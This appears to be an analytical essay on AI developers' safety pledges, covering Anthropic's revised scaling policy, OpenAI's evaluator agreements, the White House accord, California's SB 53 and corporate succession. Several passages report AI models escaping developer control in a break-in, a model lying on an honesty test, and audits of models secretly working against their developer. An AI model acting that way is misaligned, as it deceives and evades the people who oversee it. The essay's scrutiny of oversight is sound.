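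Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. It argues that the danger depends on what all developers do, so if it paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough.

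The argument about competition is serious, but competition was not new in 2026, since Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge. The pledge was valuable because it seemed to hold even if pausing became expensive. The company also concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it withdrew the pledge before finding out what keeping it would cost.

A critic discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the old policy was clearly unconditional. The critic reasons that Anthropic could have written that it would pause only if others did the same, if it had meant that. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause and call the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

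"Unconditional" is slightly too strong a word for the old commitment, because a footnote in the later 2.x versions allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. The footnote also weakens the case for rewriting the policy, because it already covered much the same emergency. Anthropic can now go ahead without the specific outside event that the footnote required.

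Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to be a "living document". Whether this answers the critics depends on how much a right to revise weakens a promise. A landlord who promises not to raise the rent, but can change his mind with a month's notice, has promised only a month's notice. Similarly, if Anthropic could revise its policy whenever it liked, it had promised only to pause or to say publicly that it no longer would.

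A commitment that a company can revise has some value. While the old version was in force, Anthropic could not have secretly trained a dangerous model without the required safeguards and still kept its word. Contract law also gives some weight to revisable policies. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had told its managers that it would find them other work if it cut their jobs, so long as its business didn't change materially. California's Supreme Court let it end the policy after a reasonable time, but only with reasonable notice and without taking away benefits that staff had already earned. Pacific Bell had given about five months' notice, whereas Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect.

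Anthropic therefore didn't break the letter of its policy by replacing it. But it had called the policy a commitment and let people rely on it when deciding where to work and which company to trust. On Scanlon's account, those people can fairly complain that the company left itself free to withdraw in the very case they cared about. Anthropic could have reserved the right to improve its tests and safeguards while requiring someone else's consent to weaken them.

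Since then the company has moved a little in that direction. According to Anthropic, version 3.2, of 29 April, gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports and to request such reviews. This power limits management's choice of reviewer but doesn't let the Trust veto weaker safeguards. The policy also keeps changing quickly. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0.

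### Altman's pledge on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. On 12 September, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with this access could read internal discussions and question staff, and might notice problems the company would not think to show a visitor.

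Altman seems to have had the authority to commit OpenAI to this. He spoke about what the company would do, not just what he thought of Amodei's idea, and hiring evaluators is an ordinary decision for a chief executive. OpenAI largely removed any doubt in October. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the company as writing, "We are committed to embedding external assessors". A company that knowingly adopts a statement made on its behalf makes the statement its own, even if the speaker had no authority at the time. But in that sentence OpenAI confirmed only that it would embed assessors, not how much access they would get.

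Altman gave no date or number of evaluators, but employee-level access has a fairly clear minimum, because people know roughly what an ordinary researcher at a company can read and whom she can talk to.

Gilbert's account requires another party to this pledge, and it is hard to identify one. Anthropic is a poor candidate because it had promised to admit evaluators regardless of what OpenAI did. Scanlon's account fits better because, after a summer of incidents, the public and the evaluators wanted assurance that someone independent would be watching, and Altman presumably meant to provide it. His post therefore bound OpenAI morally, although it probably created no enforceable contract.

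On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of assessments:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run. A broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
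| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | How models work internally during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These agreements give outsiders more access than they had before. ITPro reports that evaluators can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

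The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments. METR had asked to study internal incidents, but its first assignment covers only the training run.

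Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October also see the agreements as a retreat. One, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week, and asking colleagues why they had to negotiate for access Altman had already promised. OpenAI says it fired the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Balesni and Tomek Korbak, another of the three, believe they were fired over how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Their criticism may reflect their quarrel with the company, but anyone can compare the published terms with the pledge.

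OpenAI has some defence. Giving outsiders the same access as employees creates security risks, the evaluators helped to design the rules, and the company calls this a first phase, with longer placements to follow. Two months was perhaps too little time to do everything Altman had described. OpenAI had not kept the promise by late November, but it would be premature to call it broken.

OpenAI's explanation of the agreements is more worrying than their limits. The company presented them as supporting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. The accord requires much less access than the pledge, so OpenAI could eventually claim to have complied with the accord while the pledge lapsed without anyone withdrawing it.

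### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic and Elon Musk for xAI. The leaders of Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed. The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to the following:

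- Internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them too.
- An independent committee of the board that oversees the process and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump nevertheless called it "morally binding". He has a reasonable case, since the signatories had authority, they signed together, and Yeni Şafak gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". If it is a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, no company can withdraw alone, and Google could rebuke Meta for dropping its auditor. But the text also describes "each"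 company as committed to the controls, which could mean six separate decisions that happen to match. Scanlon's account doesn't depend on whether the commitment is joint, since the signatories wrote that they wanted to build trust with customers and the public.

The content is the weaker point. Outsiders can check whether a company has an independent board committee, but "robust" controls could mean almost anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method. A company could choose a friendly evaluator, give it a narrow task and truthfully say it had an independent assessment.

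One clause has the opposite problem. The controls are supposed to ensure that models do "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Read literally, this promises a result that no developer could honestly guarantee after the summer's incidents. The companies probably meant that they would try hard to prevent such attacks. If so, another break-in would not by itself show that a company had broken the commitment, and the dispute would again be about whether its precautions were good enough.

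### How a voluntary promise gains legal force

Nobody can sue a company merely for breaking the accord. But a company can be liable for what it tells people about its safety practices, because laws against deceptive business claims apply even to voluntary statements.

California's lawsuit of 16 November against OpenAI relies partly on such a law. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured people that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. It does not accuse OpenAI of breaking a contract with the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state also says that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed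 only 27. If that is right, the public reports could have been misleading even if each was accurate. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that its effort to understand and address the problem had been "extensive and transparent".

The state is relying on the Unfair Competition Law, as is LASST. The law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent practices, and courts treat a practice as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that a particular customer relied on the statement or that the company meant to lie. The state wants penalties, orders to stop the practices, repayment of money improperly obtained and the surrender of profits.

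*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) would make it difficult for OpenAI to argue that its remarks about how it tests unreleased models are not advertising. Nike had answered reports of bad conditions in its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to newspapers and universities. California's Supreme Court held that these could be commercial speech, and so subject to false advertising rules, because Nike was making factual claims about its own business to an audience that included customers. The case settled before a trial on whether the claims were true. OpenAI may do better by arguing that words like "robust" are opinions that no reasonable reader takes as precise.

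These laws punish companies for misleading statements but not for changing their minds. "We test dangerous models in isolation" is false on the day a company publishes it if the company doesn't do so. But a company may sincerely mean "We will pause if our safeguards fall behind" and later decide otherwise. To show that such a promise was deceptive, a claimant would normally have to show that the company never intended to keep it, or went on repeating it after giving it up. Anthropic rewrote its policy openly, so it is fairly safe from this kind of claim. A developer that leaves an old policy on its website and ignores it is at much greater risk.

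The same distinction applies to the accord. If a signatory falsely tells customers that an independent auditor checks its controls, a state can sue over that statement. But if a company signs the accord and then says nothing about it, the state has less basis to sue. Rules against deception may therefore encourage developers to make fewer or vaguer statements.

### What SB 53 adds

A legislature can avoid that problem by requiring companies to make commitments and keep them. California's *SB 53* requires each large frontier developer to write, implement and "clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A company is a large frontier developer if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a developer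 that doesn't follow its own framework, even if nobody was harmed.

The framework has to describe, among other things, how the developer:

- Decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and chooses safeguards for it.
- Uses outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards.
- Protects unreleased model weights from theft.
- Manages the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

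The statute leaves these questions to the developer. It does not set a danger threshold or require a pause. A company can therefore comply easily by promising little, and it takes on more legal risk if it promises more. This seems to be a weakness, although an undemanding framework would be public and would compare badly with competitors' frameworks.

SB 53 also allows developers to revise their frameworks, which they must review at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Fairness seemed to require Anthropic to make changes openly and give reasons, and SB 53 makes that a legal duty. But the developer needs nobody's consent, and because it can publish after making the change, people who relied on the old version may not hear about the new one until it is in force.

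A separate rule bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (DLA Piper, 2025). For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frameworks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The California State Assembly lists that exemption among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

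The exemption protects a company that reasonably but wrongly concluded from its tests that a model was safe, though it should not protect one that never checked. A spokesperson who sincerely says that the company follows its framework is acting in good faith, but the statement is hardly reasonable if nobody has checked whether it is true.

The statute defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include an AI cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The Hugging Face break-in did far less damage, but OpenAI's statements about how it keeps powerful agents under control could still be covered, because they concern a risk of something much worse. California's complaint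 nevertheless cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws in its heading, not SB 53.

SB 53 also doesn't necessarily turn a developer's best-known promises into legal duties. Anthropic writes in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that the policy may serve some regulatory requirements, but that separate compliance frameworks address the specific definitions in laws such as SB 53. If Anthropic missed a goal that appeared only in the policy, the attorney general would first have to show that the goal was part of the framework that SB 53 requires Anthropic to follow.

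## How far AI developers have kept their commitments

An attorney general who wants to enforce a safety framework first has to find out whether the developer followed it, and so does anyone else who wants to complain. People use the phrase "broken promise" for at least four situations, which need different evidence:

| State of the promise | What has happened | What an outsider needs to show it |
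|---|---|---|
| Unkept | The developer did not do what it promised | A definite promise, and evidence of what the developer did |
| Unverifiable | The developer may have kept its promise, but public evidence does not settle it | Internal documents or access to the company |
| Reinterpreted | The developer says the promise meant less than others thought | The original text, and how people read it before the dispute |
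| Withdrawn | The developer replaced the promise | Both versions and the date of the change |

Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to spend 20% of its computing power on controlling superintelligent AI was hard to verify because only OpenAI could see how it used its computers.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. Eight companies joined the original seven in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The eight commitments cover adversarial testing, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and using AI to address society's greatest challenges.

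The researchers broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They looked for evidence in documents each company published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and news reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed two months later averaged 45%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them, but none earned the point for helping citizens to understand the technology.

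Companies' average score was lowest for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The study gives this average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The difference seems to come from Palantir's score, which is 0% in the text and 100% in the charts.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. One indicator is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who might steal a model's weights. Anthropic earned the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned such a programme, while OpenAI got a zero. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* listed "Insider-Risk programs" among its security measures. OpenAI may already have had these programmes in 2024 without mentioning them, or it may have set them up later. The zero is consistent with both,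 so the promise was unverifiable at the time.

OpenAI had also never promised to tell the public about its insider-threat programme. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, is a promise to publish anything. Companies have some reason to keep security details secret, although Anthropic's example suggests they can at least say a programme exists.

A point is also weaker evidence of a kept commitment than it appears. Anthropic earned its point on insider threats by describing its own practice, which no outsider inspected. Wang and colleagues also gave companies credit for helpful steps even when their other conduct undermined the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Companies that make no audio or visual models got full credit for marking such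 content, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92%. The overall average therefore does not show that companies kept about half their promises.

The zeros on public reporting come closer to showing unkept promises, because the companies promised to publish reports that include the results of adversarial testing. Amazon got a zero because it described how it tested its Nova models but did not publish the results. It might still have a defence, since the text it signed covers only models more powerful than the industry frontier.

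The researchers recommend that companies specify in future commitments what evidence would show completion, and that they publish a progress report, perhaps six months after signing. This would take companies little work. Anthropic already had a web page listing what it had done on each of its commitments. Such a page doesn't prove that the company's account is accurate, but it gives critics specific claims to check.

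### The Future of Life Institute's grades

A company that promised little can keep every promise and still be careless. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades how responsibly companies behave, whether or not they promised to. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

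Anthropic came first with a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and the French developer Mistral all failed. Four companies appear in both assessments:

| Company | Wang and colleagues, evidence to the end of 2024 | Future of Life Institute, evidence to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |

The two assessments measure different things, so these results don't show that the companies got worse between 2024 and 2026. The index includes "existential safety", which covers a company's strategy for keeping control of highly advanced AI. No company got better than a D+ in this category, but the 2023 commitments did not include having such a strategy. Similarly, DeepSeek's F partly reflects its failure to publish a safety framework, and it could get that grade without breaking any promise.

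The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. This finding concerns promises directly, and it is stronger evidence than the grades because it depends less on the experts' opinions. Companies publish their frameworks, so anyone can compare the old version with the new one. But the finding groups companies that added a condition about competitors with those that gave up the pledge altogether. It also does not show that any of them passed a threshold and carried on while the old pledge was in force.

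The institute also campaigns for AI regulation. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign in February 2026 and lists the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence among its projects. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's release for the previous edition, describes the statement as calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed the statement and whether it took part in the institute's survey, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute or declining its survey.

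Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that several of the experts share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Another panel member, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework. The grades could still be right, but they are best read as the judgement of a well-informed panel that leans towards stricter regulation.

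Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because customers choose their own safety controls. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as those on monitoring, but a weaker excuse for having no published framework, since Mistral still decides which models to release and can test them first.

### Developers and their own frameworks

A more direct test is whether a developer followed its own framework, but there has been little independent work on this. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that outside checks on compliance with frameworks were still limited, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The article presents the work of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog that tracks changes to developers' safety policies and apparent violations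 of them. The Midas Project is also an advocacy group, and it selects cases that look like failures, so its work cannot show how often developers follow their rules.

In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. As Gallagher describes it, the rule made no exception for coding models, and an agent that writes and runs code can do more damage by lying than a chatbot can. This looks like a broken commitment, and it is easy to identify because xAI had stated a number in advance. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which lied 49% of the time, just inside the limit.

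The Midas Project's complaint about Google is harder to prove. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the mode's score on a test of abstract reasoning rose to 84.6%, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had done further evaluations before the launch. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If Google did the further evaluations, it may have kept its promise to evaluate. But it did not publish them at the time, so outsiders could not verify that it had done them.

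### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had made a firmer promise under the White House commitments, agreeing to publish a report for each major public release of a model beyond the state of the art, covering safety evaluations, significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. It made a similar promise under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it promised to be open about its risk assessments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. It also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing risks.

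Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. It had advertised the model as beating competitors by "meaningful margins", so it could hardly argue that the model was too weak to need one. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer questions about whether British or American government institutes had tested it (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

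Google published a six-page document about three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5, and a longer report in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and criticising the lack of detail about outside testing. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked the model (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

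Google failed to keep its promise for about three weeks, and its first report only partly made up for that. The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline, and Google at first released the model only as a "preview", but neither fact excuses the delay. People need a safety report while they are deciding whether to use a model, and a public preview exposes them to the same risks as a final version. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, which would include public previews.

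Google had also promised to explain outside involvement. Outsiders could not tell whether any government had tested the model until Google confirmed the British institute's role. Google did not say in its statement what the testers had found.

No government is known to have ruled on the dispute. The lawmakers were not acting for Parliament, and the campaign group PauseAI published their letter. The White House had never set up a way to monitor the 2023 commitments, so no official body was responsible for deciding.

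Google's case also differs from OpenAI's decision not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because the company's reasoning models were better on many tests. This was a reasonable argument that the 2023 promise did not cover the model, though users might still have wanted a report.

### OpenAI's reading of its own rule

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026, is about how to interpret one of OpenAI's safety commitments. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has a table that lists the risks and safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. At the "High" level for cybersecurity, the table requires protections against a misaligned model "for large-scale internal deployment". These protections are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging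 the developer's work.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that label. In the system card, the safety report released with the model, OpenAI said it monitored internal use only after the fact. It conceded that this would not prevent harm well enough to meet its own safety framework's standard for internal deployment. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the framework and therefore SB 53.

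OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required. It called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. The company said that the model had not shown such autonomy and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

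The text gives OpenAI some support. According to the column describing the risk, a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and it is natural to read a safeguard as a response to the risk beside it. Another table requires a special report on misalignment for a model with long-range autonomy and a High capability in any area. That requirement would still matter even if High cyber capability were enough by itself, because it would cover models whose High capability was in another area, such as biology.

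The critics still have the better reading. The safeguards column requires that the internal deployment be large-scale but does not mention autonomy. If OpenAI had wanted autonomy to be a condition too, it belonged in that column. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post written when the framework was new, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered these safeguards. The remark was made in passing and doesn't discuss autonomy, but its author had no stake in the later dispute. The Midas Project also rightly argues that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing a model that depended on it.

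Even on OpenAI's reading, outsiders can't verify that it complied. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgement. According to the same document, a US government testing body saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This gives some reason to doubt the company's confidence, though it does not prove that the model could run an attack without direction.

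OpenAI was also more cautious about the cybersecurity threshold than the one for long-range autonomy. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. For long-range autonomy, it treated a lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards on either reading.

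Developers have a strong incentive to make such choices, because crossing a threshold is expensive. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. OpenAI presumably faces the same pressure, but that doesn't show that anyone there acted in bad faith.

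The Hugging Face break-in made the argument more serious. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that the models involved clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that the models had worked on their own for days. They were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the break-in does not show that OpenAI was wrong in February. But it suggests that by July even OpenAI's narrower reading would have required protections against misalignment, at least if OpenAI was using these models internally on a large scale. OpenAI could argue that a test is not a deployment, but then a rule meant to stop models escaping its control would not cover tests, during which they might escape.

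Johnston and others also thought that the models had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI's framework commits it to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnston accepted that this was open to dispute, since one version of the test requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not directly say whether the models had reached that level. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run of one kind. This is some evidence that the company will accept delays under its framework, though pausing one run is less than halting development.

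No court or regulator is known to have decided whether OpenAI broke its framework over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. It served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, but the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) links the subpoena to an investigation of incidents caused by OpenAI's operations and models. The state's November lawsuit is also about such incidents.

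The Midas Project made a second accusation in September, after the release of Astra. It said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This should be easier to settle than the February dispute because anyone can check whether a document is public, although OpenAI might still dispute what the assessments had to contain or when they were due.

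OpenAI wrote in February that future versions of the framework would make its intended meaning more explicit. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was preparing a new version by August. If OpenAI adds the autonomy condition, it alone will have settled the argument about future models, and nobody outside the company will have decided what the old rule required.

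## How responsibility lasts when staff, leaders and legal form change

OpenAI can settle what its framework means by rewriting it, because the company that wrote the old rule still exists and controls the text. But people may doubt that a developer is still the same organisation if its founders leave, its legal form changes or another company buys it. Anyone who wants it to keep an old promise or repair an old harm then has to show that it still has that duty.

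### Perpetual succession

Under company law, a company continues to exist whatever happens to the people in it, a rule called perpetual succession. Its directors can resign, its shareholders can sell and its founder can die, and it still owns the same property and owes the same debts until someone winds it up. *Corporate Identity*, by the American law professor Diamantis (2022), describes the law's view of corporate sameness as "stubborn". A company that replaces its owners, managers or compliance rules keeps its criminal liability. It loses that liability only by ceasing to exist, for example when a state revokes its charter or a court takes all its assets.

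Organisations can keep promises for a long time. In 1648 a Dutch water board borrowed money by selling a bond that pays interest for ever. Yale University bought the bond in 2003, and the water board that now does the same work still pays the interest. Everyone who agreed to the loan died centuries ago, but few people would think this cancels the debt.

The legal rule deserves some moral weight, mainly because people need to rely on organisations for longer than any one person stays in a job. If a developer's promises expired when the staff who made them left, nobody could rely on them for long, and managers could escape a promise by dismissing whoever insisted on keeping it. A company that keeps the patents, customers and reputation its former staff built up can also hardly justify refusing the obligations they left behind.

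But legal continuity can mean very little, because a company may sell its business, dismiss its staff and still exist as a name and a bank account. Its owners may also move everything valuable into a new legal person with no history.

### Four tests of sameness

Philosophers have proposed other ways to tell whether a group has survived a change. *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change* (Lasagni 2022) describes a debate between those who think a group lasts as long as it keeps the same members and those who think it lasts as long as it keeps the same structure.

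The "same people" test suits groups with no organisation beyond their members. French calls these aggregates and gives the example of a lynch mob. If different people gather the next night, they are a different mob. He contrasts aggregates with conglomerates, such as companies, whose identity doesn't depend on who belongs to them. Pfeiffer, in *The Central Distinction in the Theory of Corporate Moral Personhood*, objects that the difference is one of degree. That seems right for AI developers. Three founders who decide everything together informally are close to an aggregate, even if they have registered a company. A developer with thousands of staff is closer to a conglomerate, since it clearly remains the same organisation when somebody joins.

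The "same decision structure" test explains why large organisations survive turnover. French stresses that people in a company fill roles in which others can replace them. Collins, in *Organizations as Wrongdoers*, compares a structure to a recipe, which specifies how to use the onion and the garlic but not which onion to use. On her view, an organisation is a group of people who fill the roles in such a structure. Organisations also change their roles and reporting lines. Collins accounts for this by holding that two structures can belong to the same organisation at different times if the later one is "descended in the right way" from the earlier one.

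An organisation plausibly remains the same one through a change if it made the change through its own procedures, as when a board votes to reorganise under its existing rules. If a stranger buys a bankrupt developer's computers and hires some of its engineers, the old developer's procedures didn't produce the new organisation, so the new one isn't a continuation of the old one.

Under the "same function" test, an organisation lasts as long as it keeps doing the same job. Rose, Schaffer and Tobia, whom Diamantis cites, concluded that people judge whether social objects persist mainly by whether their purpose seems to continue. This helps to explain why the public thinks of OpenAI as the company that makes ChatGPT, whichever legal entity makes it. But function can't be enough by itself, since two rival developers may do the same job and still be different organisations.

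The fourth test is whether the organisation is still the same legal person. Anyone can look this up in a company register, and the answer is usually clear, but owners can arrange the legal structure to get the answer they want.

Diamantis (2018), in *Corporate Essence and Identity in Criminal Law*, proposes a narrower test for punishment. A company today is the same criminal as a past one only if it still has the organisational defect that led to the crime. He draws on experiments about a fictional school in Nazi Germany. People were more likely to say it had become a different school when it replaced Nazi ideology with ordinary subjects than when it only changed its administrators. If a developer committed a crime because nobody checked its tests, and a more careful company then absorbed it and imposed its own checks, Diamantis would say the criminal no longer exists.

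This account explains well when punishment loses much of its point, but it is doubtful as an account of identity. A developer that repairs its testing can apologise for what it did before, and it could not do that if the repair had made it a different company. Diamantis compares a reformed company to a person who says "I'm a different person now". People often accept this as a reason to be lenient, but they don't take it literally. It is simpler to say that the reformed developer is the same company and deserves less blame than it did.

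A group agent's judgements come from its procedures, so the structure test seems the best guide to whether the same agent still exists. The legal person remains important because courts, creditors and victims need to know whom to pursue.

### What passes to a successor

Even after someone has decided whether a changed organisation is still the same one, the duty to keep a promise, the duty to repair harm and the blame for a wrong may fall on different parties.

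Suppose a developer promises outside researchers two years of access to its model, and one of its agents carelessly deletes a hospital's records. The developer then sells its model and name to another company and closes. The buyer is its successor, an organisation that takes over the business, assets or legal identity of an earlier one.

The hospital needs money, and the buyer can owe it some without having done anything wrong. If the whole sale price went to the old shareholders, both they and the buyer gained from a deal that left the hospital without compensation. Collins similarly argues that members of an organisation who had no part in a wrong can still owe a share of the cost, because they benefited from it or can repair the relationship it damaged, though those involved owe more.

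The researchers' case depends on what the buyer leads them to expect. If the buyer keeps the developer's name and leaves the access policy on the website, it is using the trust the promise created and should honour that promise. If the buyer says openly before the sale that access will end, the researchers have a complaint against the developer for selling the model without protecting them. In either case, the developer could not free itself from the promise just by naming the buyer as the new promisor, because the researchers agreed to rely on the developer and not on whichever company it chose.

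Blame for the deleted records doesn't pass to the buyer, because the buyer didn't delete them. But the buyer may inherit the bad practices that led to the deletion. If it learns that the agents are dangerous and keeps running them in the same way, it deserves blame for its own decision. In a merger where the two organisations combine their procedures and staff, however, the new organisation is partly a continuation of the old developer, so it makes sense for it to admit what the developer did.

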